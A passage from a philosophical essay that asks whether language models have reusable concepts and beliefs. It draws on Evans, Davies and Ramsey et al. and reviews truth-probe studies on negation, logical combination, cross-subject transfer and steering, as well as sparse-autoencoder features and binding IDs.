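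Davies also used revision to distinguish two structured theories. In one, the rule for combining names with predicates is stated once, separately from the predicate clauses. In the other, each of the ten predicate clauses includes its own copy of the rule. If speakers began to use all hundred sentences to describe how things were yesterday, a speaker with the separate rule would need to change one thing, and a speaker with ten copies would need to change ten. So a mind could have reusable states for people and properties but no single state for predication, the act of saying something of something. A language model could also be like this, combining "Paris" with "is in France" by one method and with "is old" by another.

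### Causal systematicity

Davies's condition of causal systematicity applies to a pattern in what a system does, such as taking every sentence containing "John" to be about John. The system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if one internal state or mechanism is a common cause of every case. Ten similar mechanisms, each responsible for one sentence, would not meet the condition.

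A transformer satisfies a loosely stated version of this condition before any training. Every occurrence of the token "Paris" enters the model as the same vector, which is then a common cause of everything the model does with sentences about Paris. The condition is informative only when applied to later states, which help determine whether the model treats a statement as true. Crispin Wright raised a related objection to Davies, arguing that a theory could match a speaker's causal structure and show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words rather than their meanings. Alexander Miller replied that a theory constrained to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever form its clauses take. That may answer Wright's objection about theories, but it leaves open what a given internal state responds to. One way to find out is to change the words while keeping the subject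 the same. If the model uses the same state for "Paris is in France" and for a text that mentions "the city where the Louvre stands", that state responds to more than a particular token.

A very strict version of causal systematicity has the opposite fault. A network that spreads its information across all its weights may have no separate mechanism for John, so the strict version would group it with look-up tables, even though a network can often handle new combinations and a look-up table cannot. The condition should therefore allow a pattern of activity spread over many units to count as one state, provided that the pattern recurs across thoughts about John and has the same effect in each.

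Davies drew a stronger conclusion in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, arguing that our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers supports a language of thought and is therefore in tension with connectionist models of the mind. If one mechanism handles every inference about John, each thought about John must have some feature to which the mechanism responds, and Davies regarded such features as syntactic. The claim that there must be such a feature is convincing, but the feature could be a direction in activation space that is present whenever the system thinks about John. If that counts as syntax, a network can have syntax without containing anything much like a sentence.

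### A network that judged sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made an early attempt to find beliefs in a network, but they looked for something other than shared concepts. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. Eight input units encoded the animal and another eight a feature, such as fur or fins. These units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

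Ramsey and colleagues then asked where in the network they could find the belief that dogs have fur. In ordinary psychology, a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, and each can have its own effects. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train isn't running, and he infers that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. There seemed to be no such fact about which stored propositions the network used, because every answer drew on many of the same weights, and each weight helped to store many propositions.

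They also trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new belief. Ramsey and colleagues didn't claim that human memory works like this, but they concluded that if it does, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

Some critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep their beliefs for years, whereas the pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they argued that such dispositions, unlike Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train, cannot be causally separated from one another. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*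 (2008) disputes this last step with a counterexample to the idea that representations stored in the same nodes and connections must all be active together. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects more generally that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary belief in tables, but that does not show that there are no tables.

Whatever the outcome of that dispute, the lack of a separate item for each proposition is poor evidence that a system lacks reusable concepts. Evans's structured speaker understands "John is bald" without having a separate state for that sentence, while the speaker with the list has one item per sentence. A system can also have both reusable concepts and a separate item for each proposition. In the semantic networks that Ramsey and colleagues used for comparison, each concept has a node that many propositions share, and each proposition has its own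 node, which one can delete without disturbing the rest.

The small network also gives a little evidence about concepts. It had learned that dogs have legs but had not encountered "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", and it classified the first as true and the second as false. This looks like recombination, but the published codes also allowed a shortcut. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs each switch on at least four of the eight feature units, while those for scales, fins and gills switch on only two. A network with no concept of a leg could therefore get all the training propositions and both new ones right by classifying a statement as true if it joined a mammal to a code with many active units or a fish to a code with few. Ramsey and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, and their argument about beliefs did not depend on whether the network used it.

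### Paris and Rome, France and Italy

A small table shows what a truth probe can and cannot detect from separate information about the parts of a statement. Paris, Rome, France and Italy give four statements of the form "*city* is in *country*". In this example, the probe's score is the sum of a score for the city (p for Paris, r for Rome) and a score for the country (f for France, i for Italy).

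| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | True: p + f | False: p + i |
| Rome | False: r + f | True: r + i |

The scores of the two true statements add up to p + f + r + i, and so do the scores of the two false ones. If both true statements scored higher than both false ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of the four numbers can sort all four statements correctly. The best possible result is three out of four. For example, with p = 2, f = 1 and r = i = 0, the scores are 3 for Paris and France, 2 for Paris and Italy, 1 for Rome and France, and 0 for Rome and Italy. A threshold of 2.5 sorts every statement correctly except "Rome is in Italy".

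The same limit applies to a linear probe if the activation vector h only records which city and which country the statement mentions. If h is the sum of a city vector and a country vector, then w·h is the sum of a city score and a country score. The same is true if h stores the two vectors side by side, because a linear probe still adds their contributions. So a linear probe that sorts all four statements must be using something the model has computed from the city and the country together.

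This conclusion is justified only if the researcher tests the complete table. If a researcher tests only "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in France", the probe can succeed by giving Paris a higher score than Rome. Large collections of true and false statements can leave out many combinations, and some countries may appear more often in the true statements.

The probe must also be simple. The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained had to learn the same kind of table, in which dogs have fleas but not fins, and fish have fins but not fleas. Adding a score for the animal to a score for the feature can't separate the two true statements from the two false ones, but the network separated them with four hidden units. A probe with its own hidden units could work out the answer from separate vectors for Paris and France, and its success might then show only what the probe had computed.

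### Association and predication

Even if the model has combined the city with the country, it may not have represented one as being in the other. Paris appears with France in more texts than with Italy, so a model that had learned only how strongly each pair is associated could separate the true statements in the table from the false ones. The strength of that association is a fact about the pair, but it doesn't distinguish the thing described from what the statement says about it.

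Swapping the roles in a statement can reveal whether a signal measures more than association. "France is in Paris" contains the same words as "Paris is in France" but is false, and a signal for association alone would give both the same score. This swap is too easy, though, because a model could learn to reject every statement of the form "*country* is in *city*" without considering France or Paris. A better test would use a relation in which the same things can sensibly fill either role, and would include true and false statements with each thing in each role.

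In the game of rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, while the three reversed statements are false. Each object is the winner in one true statement and one false one, and the same holds for losers. Adding a score for the winner to a score for the loser therefore can't separate the true statements from the false ones, because both sets have the same total. Word association can't separate them either, because each true statement has a false partner containing the same words. A linear probe that got all six right would be using a signal that depended on both objects and their roles. But the model might have memorised the six sentences, so this result wouldn't show that it could reuse the concepts elsewhere.

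### Composed contents and a uniform truth signal

A model might have contents composed of concepts without having a single truth signal that covers statements about geography, medicine and arithmetic, or vice versa. The table gives a possible system for each combination.

| | One truth signal for every subject | Different truth signals for different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Contents composed of concepts | A database that splits each claim into subject, relation and object, checks it, and records the result in one place | A database that splits claims in the same way but records results in one place for geography and another for medicine |
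| Contents not composed of concepts | An answer key listing a million whole sentences, with a tick or a cross beside each | A collection of alarms, each with its own output, and each responding to one kind of situation, such as a hawk diving on a beetle |

If a probe trained on statements about geography also works on statements about medicine, that is good evidence for a uniform truth signal. But a probe trained on the answer key's ticks and crosses would transfer just as well, although the key has no more structure than a phrase book. Conversely, if a database kept separate records for geography and medicine, a probe would fail to transfer between them, even if the database used the same concept of Uganda in both. Poor transfer is therefore a reason to doubt that the model has one truth signal, but only indirectly a reason to doubt that it has concepts.

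Evans's constraint concerns composition alone. Belief may also require some uniformity, since believing is supposed to be the same attitude whatever the belief is about. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their standards for belief. How much a lack of uniformity matters depends on whether the system combines what it records separately. Suppose a system accepts that Kampala is in Uganda, which it records under geography, and that yellow fever occurs in Uganda, which it records under medicine. If it warns a traveller to Kampala about yellow fever, the two records function much like a single attitude, even though researchers have to probe for them in different places. If it never combines them, there is more reason to say that it has two narrower states than that it has beliefs.

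### Held-out combinations, swapped roles and single-concept interventions

A test with held-out combinations uses statements whose parts all appeared in a system's training, but never together. Withholding "Paris is in France" from a probe is not enough, because the model's own training text probably contains that statement thousands of times. An invented case avoids this problem. If a prompt says that Veltin is an Italian-speaking town in Switzerland, a model that can combine its concepts should treat "Veltin is in Europe" as true and "Veltin is in Italy" as false, and should expect shops in Veltin to take Swiss francs. The prompt mentions Italian because association alone would favour Italy. The small network's success with "Cats have legs" was weak evidence partly because its training on dogs already favoured the right answer.

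The held-out statements must also be ones the system could work out to be true or false. Evans's structured speaker understands "Mary is bald" after learning who Mary is, but can't tell from the concepts alone whether she is bald. A model that misjudges such a statement doesn't know the fact, but it could still have the thought.

Tests with swapped roles should grade statements in pairs, with a pass only when both are right. A signal that ignores roles gives "Rock beats scissors" and "Scissors beats rock" the same score, so it always gets exactly one right. Its accuracy would be 50 per cent on single statements but zero on pairs. A useful addition is "Scissors loses to rock", which reverses the order of the nouns but keeps their roles. A signal that follows word order might classify this statement as false, along with "Scissors beats rock", whereas one that follows roles should classify it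 as true.

A researcher can test Evans's idea about revision inside the model by intervening on a single concept. Suppose the researcher replaces whatever the model uses for Paris with whatever it uses for Rome while it processes the four statements about France and Italy. If the model has concept-level structure, "Paris is in France" should now register as false and "Paris is in Italy" as true, while the two statements about Rome should stay as they were. Altering an entry in a list would change only one of the four. Adding a multiple of w to the activations would raise the scores of all four, so it would provide no evidence about Paris in particular. In Evans's language, these three interventions would affect ten sentences, one sentence and one hundred sentences, respectively.

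Replacing the state is more informative than erasing it, because Davies's nutrient case shows that a list can also lose all its entries about one thing at once. The replacement must come late enough in the model's processing. Swapping the vectors for the tokens "Paris" and "Rome" at the first layer has the same effect as typing a different word, and any model would respond to that. A more demanding test would find the state for Paris using sentences that contain the name, then replace it while the model processes the sentence "The city where the Louvre stands is in France."

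## What truth probes show across negation, logical combination and subject matter

Most experiments with truth probes vary whole statements rather than the concepts inside them. Researchers train a probe on one kind of statement, then test it on negated statements, statements joined by "and" or "or", oddly worded statements, or statements about another subject. The results show how widely a truth signal extends, but they are less direct evidence about whether the signal depends on reusable concepts, and several have simpler explanations.

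### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They chose these standards because a state that met them would help explain why a model performs well and predict what it will do. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only with settled facts that the model should know, and such facts share properties other than truth. Many are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detected either of these properties would score well without detecting truth.

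Coherence includes consistency, even when a statement is reworded, but Herrmann and Levinstein also require the state to be "rich", which means the same probe should work on logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Richness resembles the generality constraint because both require an ability to extend from some contents to others built from the same parts, but for richness the parts are whole sentences. If we marked each of Evans's one hundred sentences true or false and added rules for "not", "and" and "or", the resulting system could evaluate every logical combination of them without having any state for John.

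Some rewordings come closer to what Evans had in mind. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. A model could match such sentences one pair at a time from a list, but to succeed with many new pairs of objects, it would have to keep track of which object was on which side.

Uniformity requires that the same method decode truth across all subjects. If a model stored truth along one line but reversed the direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count two methods. They would be more lenient if the signal appeared at different layers for simple and complex sentences, provided that researchers had a theory of where to look. Because uniformity concerns subjects rather than concepts, an answer key that marks whole sentences true or false can also be uniform.

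Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes. They probed both the running vector for each token and the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units of the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions consistent across domains. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays certain basic roles. How much these results show about concepts depends on whether a system without concepts could pass the same tests.

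### Negation

*Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains that much of this work aims to deal with confident falsehoods by reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal states. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and it worked on subjects they had left out of its training. Their statements covered six topics, including cities and animals, but all were affirmative.

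Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore not learned to detect truth in general from the affirmative statements.

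Burns and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2022 that used no labels. Their method searches for a direction along which the scores of a claim and its negation add up to about one, as the probabilities of contradictory claims do. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile, because many properties besides truth meet this condition. If most Westerners believe a claim, they disbelieve its negation, so "believed by most Westerners" meets the condition as well as "true" does.

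Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler probes and more carefully controlled sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with their negations. Within each set, true and false statements separated along a line, but that line pointed in a different direction for affirmative statements about cities than for negated ones. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a unified truth feature. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the result as weak evidence against uniformity.

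In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that there are two directions, and a little algebra shows how this could explain the failures. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the part of the activation vector that varies with truth is tg + tsq, where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction that depends on the sentence's polarity, that is, on whether it is affirmative or negated. True and false affirmative statements then differ along g + q, while true and false negated statements differ along g − q. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will use w = g + q. When a researcher applies it to a negated statement, the part of the score that depends on truth is

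t(g + q)·(g − q) = t(|g|² − |q|²).

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than q. If the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing, and if q is longer, it labels true statements false and false statements true.

The product ts is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". The direction q therefore tracks whether the city and country match, regardless of the word "not". A mere association between "Paris" and "France" would produce the same pattern.

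Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for both directions at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters. Their main results concern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe always scores the false statement higher.

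From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified other affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The lengths of the two directions also changed across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage.

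These results suggest that the model first represents whether the city and the country go together and only later processes "not". A system that computed the truth of a negated statement from the statement inside it would behave like this. This is some evidence of composition at the level of whole statements, which is what richness requires, but it doesn't show how the model combines Paris with being in France.

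In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due more to the models than to the probes. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 ranks the false statement above the true one in four out of ten pairs.

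The choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues picked one layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they picked layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and the algebra predicts poor transfer to negated statements. But they probed the 70B models at a similar relative depth (layer 33 of 80), so the larger models may take account of negation earlier in their processing.

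In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on the negated statements. With a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, negation did not reduce the separation between true and false statements. This model's activations therefore contain the information needed to evaluate negated statements, even where a probe trained on affirmative statements can't detect it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed despite some training on negation, but they were used on earlier models, and the Llama-2-7B result suggests that those models may have handled negation less consistently.

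In all these experiments, the probe itself might create the signal it appears to find. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. On statements about classes of animals, the AUROC of their four probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The signal therefore comes from the model's training, but this test can't show whether training produced a representation of truth or a record of which words belong together.

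### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or", using facts that the training had covered. With Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than guessing on both kinds of combination, and on three topics they did better with "and" than with "or". Bao and colleagues point out that the model has to evaluate both parts, interpret the connecting word and combine the results. A high AUROC doesn't show that it has done the last two, because a signal that only counted the true parts would rank the combinations perfectly.

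| True parts | Signal | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | True | True |
| One | 1 | False | True |
| Neither | 0 | False | False |

The signal is the same whether "and" or "or" joins the parts, yet every true "and" statement has a higher signal than every false one, and the same holds for "or" statements. A better test would mix the two kinds of statement and apply a single threshold. When only one part is true, "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true, so if the signal ignored the connecting word, the threshold would misclassify one of them.

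Poulis and colleagues' counting tasks make it harder for an additive signal to succeed. For example, the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" is true, but it would be false with one German city or with three, so adding up the German cities is not enough. A probe trained on simple statements about cities did well on "and" statements and on counting statements with only two cities, which a model can evaluate without counting. Its performance dropped sharply with five or six cities. A probe trained on the two-city version reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version.

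Gaps in the model's knowledge of geography can't explain this failure, because all the tasks used the same knowledge about cities. The model also evaluated the statements to some extent, since a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82 on others of the same kind. Poulis and colleagues think that truth directions break down when a model has to keep track of intermediate results. Their arithmetic tasks support this explanation, since probes for sums with one operation worked well, but those for two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The difficult counting statements were also longer, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed.

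Logical combination can also test degrees of belief. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that a town is in France should be 30 per cent confident that it isn't. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model representations with formal theories of degrees of belief, using true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, and found little exact coherence. It recommends using the formal theory to measure how close models come to coherence, rather than as a pass-or-fail test. That seems right, since people's degrees of belief are not exactly coherent either. But a model could be perfectly coherent in this sense even if it had only one hundred sentences and treated each as an unstructured whole.

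### Transfer between subjects

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) give the most direct argument against a uniform truth signal. They asked models questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct from its activations at the end of the answer. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes trained on each of three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

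They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, but two of the general-knowledge probes had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models with up to eight billion parameters, where no two directions for science, biology and common misconceptions had a cosine above 0.31.

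"Orthogonal" overstates the first of these results, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen's activations would rarely have a cosine above 0.05. Two probes can also have perpendicular directions and still work on each other's data, if the model stores the same information in two places and each probe uses a different one. The failures of transfer are therefore better evidence than the angles.

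A more serious limitation is that Azizian and colleagues used their probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Suppose a model confidently gives the wrong date for a battle. A probe that detected the model's beliefs perfectly would group this answer with the correct ones, and Azizian and colleagues would count that as an error. A model may also make mistakes in biology because it lacks a fact and in mathematics because it miscalculates. Predicting these mistakes could therefore require different directions even if the model has a single signal for belief.

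Experiments in which the model reads true and false statements are more relevant, and they provide better evidence for a uniform signal. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and applied it to statements about cities, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and". Its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96. A probe cannot learn from arithmetic which cities are in which countries, so this result is hard to explain by anything specific to geography. The probe might instead detect that a sentence ends as the model would have predicted, since both "52" and "France" are predictable endings. The negated statements count against the simplest version of this explanation, because "Australia" is not an especially predictable ending for "The city of Paris is not in".

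Transfer was even better when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. The probe trained on single-operation equations reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the same statements about cities, and the probe trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred poorly without the question, reached 0.96. Yet for these statements the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. A question requires the model to compute an answer, and "yes" is the same answer whether the subject is geography or arithmetic. The probe may therefore be detecting the upcoming answer, in which case its success across subjects is weaker evidence of belief.

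Some researchers have tried to find a uniform signal by training a probe on many subjects at once, which is how Mendozza and Søgaard obtained directions that were consistent across domains. But a probe can do well on every subject in its training data even if the model uses a different direction for each. Suppose truth in geography lies along a and truth in medicine along b, with a and b at right angles. Let t be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A probe along a + b gives a geographical statement the score t(a + b)·a = t|a|² and a medical one the score t(a + b)·b = t|b|², so it classifies both correctly. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on all seven datasets together performed about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, as we would expect if each dataset had its own direction at right angles to the others.

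The important test is therefore whether the combined probe works on a subject absent from its training. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and found that it performed substantially worse on the seventh. They also tried to build the best direction for the seventh dataset from the directions for the other six, but it still did worse than a probe trained specifically for that dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports more encouraging results. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single task failed to generalise, but training on more than 40 varied datasets improved generalisation. Training on 40 datasets rather than six favours features that the datasets share over the peculiarities of each. The disagreement may therefore be largely about how much variety a probe needs in its training data.

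### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar names

A truth signal that depends on concepts should survive changes of wording that preserve the concepts and their roles. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models from four families by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. To estimate how far the altered statements differed from the models' training data, they also measured each set's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words of a text poorly.

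Haller and colleagues tested three methods of separating true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On simple unaltered statements, all three achieved an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation became worse as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the statements less predictable. Translation also reduced it, even though the translated statements were no less predictable. Haller and colleagues had trained new probes on the altered statements, so they attribute the losses to the model's representations. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

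The results for word order are the most relevant to concepts, because the rearranged sentences contain the same words in the same roles. The results for typos are less informative, because a typo can split a familiar name such as "Paris" into unfamiliar tokens, which may prevent the model from applying its concept of Paris. The word-order results may also have an explanation that doesn't involve concepts. The probes read only the activations at the end of each statement, and rearranging a sentence changes which word comes last, so the information might still be present at another word.

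Haller and colleagues' results for larger models seem to conflict with those of Bao and colleagues. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 was the best model at negation in Bao and colleagues' study, but the least robust to changes of wording in Haller and colleagues'. However, negating "Paris is in Spain" changes its meaning and leaves it in ordinary English, whereas misspelling it keeps the meaning but makes the English unusual, so a model could improve at one and not the other. Haller and colleagues' results also depended on how they measured truth, since larger models were slightly more robust when the model was asked whether a statement was true. Their non-linear probe may have performed poorly on the 70B model because its activation vectors are longer, which gives a probe more irrelevant patterns to learn.

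Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, changed the names instead of the wording. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, they included some about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and some about things from familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home.

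For each of sixteen models, they first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. In the worst case, this was 32.7 per cent of those it had classified as true before. Relabelling the fictional statements had a much smaller effect. They also tested the models without probes by putting 100 invented statements in the prompt and asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. In this test, a model stopped labelling as many as 36.3 per cent of the truths it had previously labelled as true.

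Dies and colleagues describe these losses as retractions of beliefs, which fits the version with prompts better than the version with probes, where only the labels changed and the model and its activations stayed the same. The probe results show that statements about invented places lie close to factual statements in activation space. This is a problem for the idea that the signal depends only on concepts, because a model has almost no concept of Norminsk to combine with anything. Dies and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect both linguistic form and familiarity with the subject. But a person who reads that Norminsk is in Jamoates may also take it for an ordinary fact about somewhere obscure, so the closeness of the two kinds of statement doesn't show that the model lacks concepts of real places.

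### Steering and use

To test whether a model used its representation of truth to answer questions, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether a statement was true or false and changed its activations before it answered. For a true statement, they replaced the part that seemed to represent truth with the part for falsehood, then checked how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. A researcher who changes a model's internal representation of a noun from plural to singular knows which verb form to expect. Belief has no comparable rule, because an honest speaker and a liar can share a belief and say opposite things. Asking the model whether a statement is true avoids this difficulty but tests only one kind of behaviour, which is not enough for belief by Stich's standard.

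There is some evidence that truth probes detect more than the answer the model is about to give. In 2023, Kevin Liu and colleagues documented several ways in which probes and outputs disagree, and found that the probes were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted the truth of unambiguous statements with 94 per cent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and infers that a model may give a wrong answer even though its earlier layers have computed the right one. Such disagreement also means that the model sometimes fails to use the truth signal, which counts against the signal meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth criterion.

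Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results are a stronger sign that models use a truth signal, because steering reliably changed the models' behaviour. They found single attention heads especially promising, and *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* also found that probes worked better on the outputs of attention heads than on the activations of whole layers. Attention heads move information between words, so a truth signal there might depend on how a model combines a subject with a predicate. But pushing activations along a truth direction doesn't test what the signal depends on.

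### Familiar combinations and unswapped roles

The experiments on negation, "and" and "or" are designed to test a probe on facts that appeared in its training data in another form. If a probe trained on "Paris is in France" succeeds on "Paris is not in Spain", it has generalised to a new sentence form, but both statements concern a familiar city and familiar countries. Azaria and Mitchell held out whole topics, and Azizian and colleagues held out whole datasets, which is a severe test of the probe. But in all these cases, the language model's own training data probably included most of the facts, so its activations could have contained a stored judgement of whether each was true.

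None of the changes in these experiments swaps the roles of the two names in a sentence. Negation, typos, translation and Yoda's word order all leave Paris as the thing located and France as its location. A signal that measured how strongly two names are associated, and reversed when the sentence contained "not", could therefore do well on most of the statements about cities. Such a signal would explain the arithmetic results less easily, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a separate association for every sum. But the probes also had the most trouble with arithmetic that involved more than one operation.

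The invented names that Dies and colleagues used could provide a stricter test. Their statements about the town of Norminsk had no truth value, because the prompt did not include its location. Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's reading of it. Researchers could therefore describe an invented town in a prompt, as in the Veltin example, and then probe statements that combine its name with familiar predicates.

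## Decoding concepts and how they are bound into propositions

A truth probe gives one score for a whole statement, so it can't show which concepts the model used or how it put them together. Other methods decode the concepts themselves. Chalmers considers using them to log every concept that is active in a model, but his example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" shows that a log of concepts would not be a log of propositions. An entry for "not" would distinguish these two, but "Greg lives in Italy and Laura does not live in Peru" would still produce the same entries as "Greg does not live in Italy and Laura lives in Peru". The log would also have to record binding, which is whatever in the model marks which concepts belong together and in which roles.

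### Features for single concepts

The best-known method for decoding concepts uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors. Its middle layer is a much longer vector in which almost every entry must be zero. Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any moment. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this unit, the model wrote about the bridge obsessively.

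Researchers call such units features. A feature is a plausible candidate for a reusable concept because it becomes active in many texts about the same thing and affects what the model writes. The match is imperfect, though, since the bridge feature also becomes active for other bridges, and only just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature. Chalmers adds that a feature for sycophancy may accompany flattering behaviour without being a concept of flattery.

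Even features that matched concepts perfectly would not show what is predicated of what. The features for Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru would all be active during "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", and also if the two names were swapped. A researcher could note which word each feature accompanied and work out from the word order who lives where. But then the researcher would be doing the binding, and the record of active features would not show how the model does it, or whether it does.

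A feature for each whole proposition would solve this problem. Chalmers thinks some features may be of this kind, but he rules out that all propositions are encoded this way. A model that represented a thousand people and two hundred countries would need 200,000 features just to encode who lives where, and it would then be like Evans's speaker who has a separate entry for every sentence.

### Binding vectors

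In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) investigated how models keep such pairs apart. In their main task, a short text says that two people live in the capitals of two different countries, and the model must say which city one of them lives in. The pairs are random, so the model cannot have learned them in training. Mere association, such as that between "Paris" and "France", could explain many results with truth probes, but there is no comparable association between "Greg" and "Italy".

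Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair its own marker, which they call a binding ID. With "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", the mechanism would work like this:

1. The model adds a marker for the first pair to its activations for "Greg" and "Italy".
2. It adds a different marker to its activations for "Laura" and "Peru".
3. When a question asks where Greg lives, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Greg's.

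Suppose that the activation vector for "Italy" is g(Italy) + c₁ and the one for "Peru" is g(Peru) + c₂. Here g gives the part that depends on the country, and c₁ and c₂ are the markers for the first and second pairs. (Names have corresponding markers of their own.) Researchers can estimate the difference d = c₂ − c₁ by comparing the second country's activations with the first's over hundreds of texts, so that the parts due to particular countries average out. They can then add d to the vector for "Italy" and subtract it from the vector for "Peru":

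g(Italy) + c₁ + d = g(Italy) + c₂

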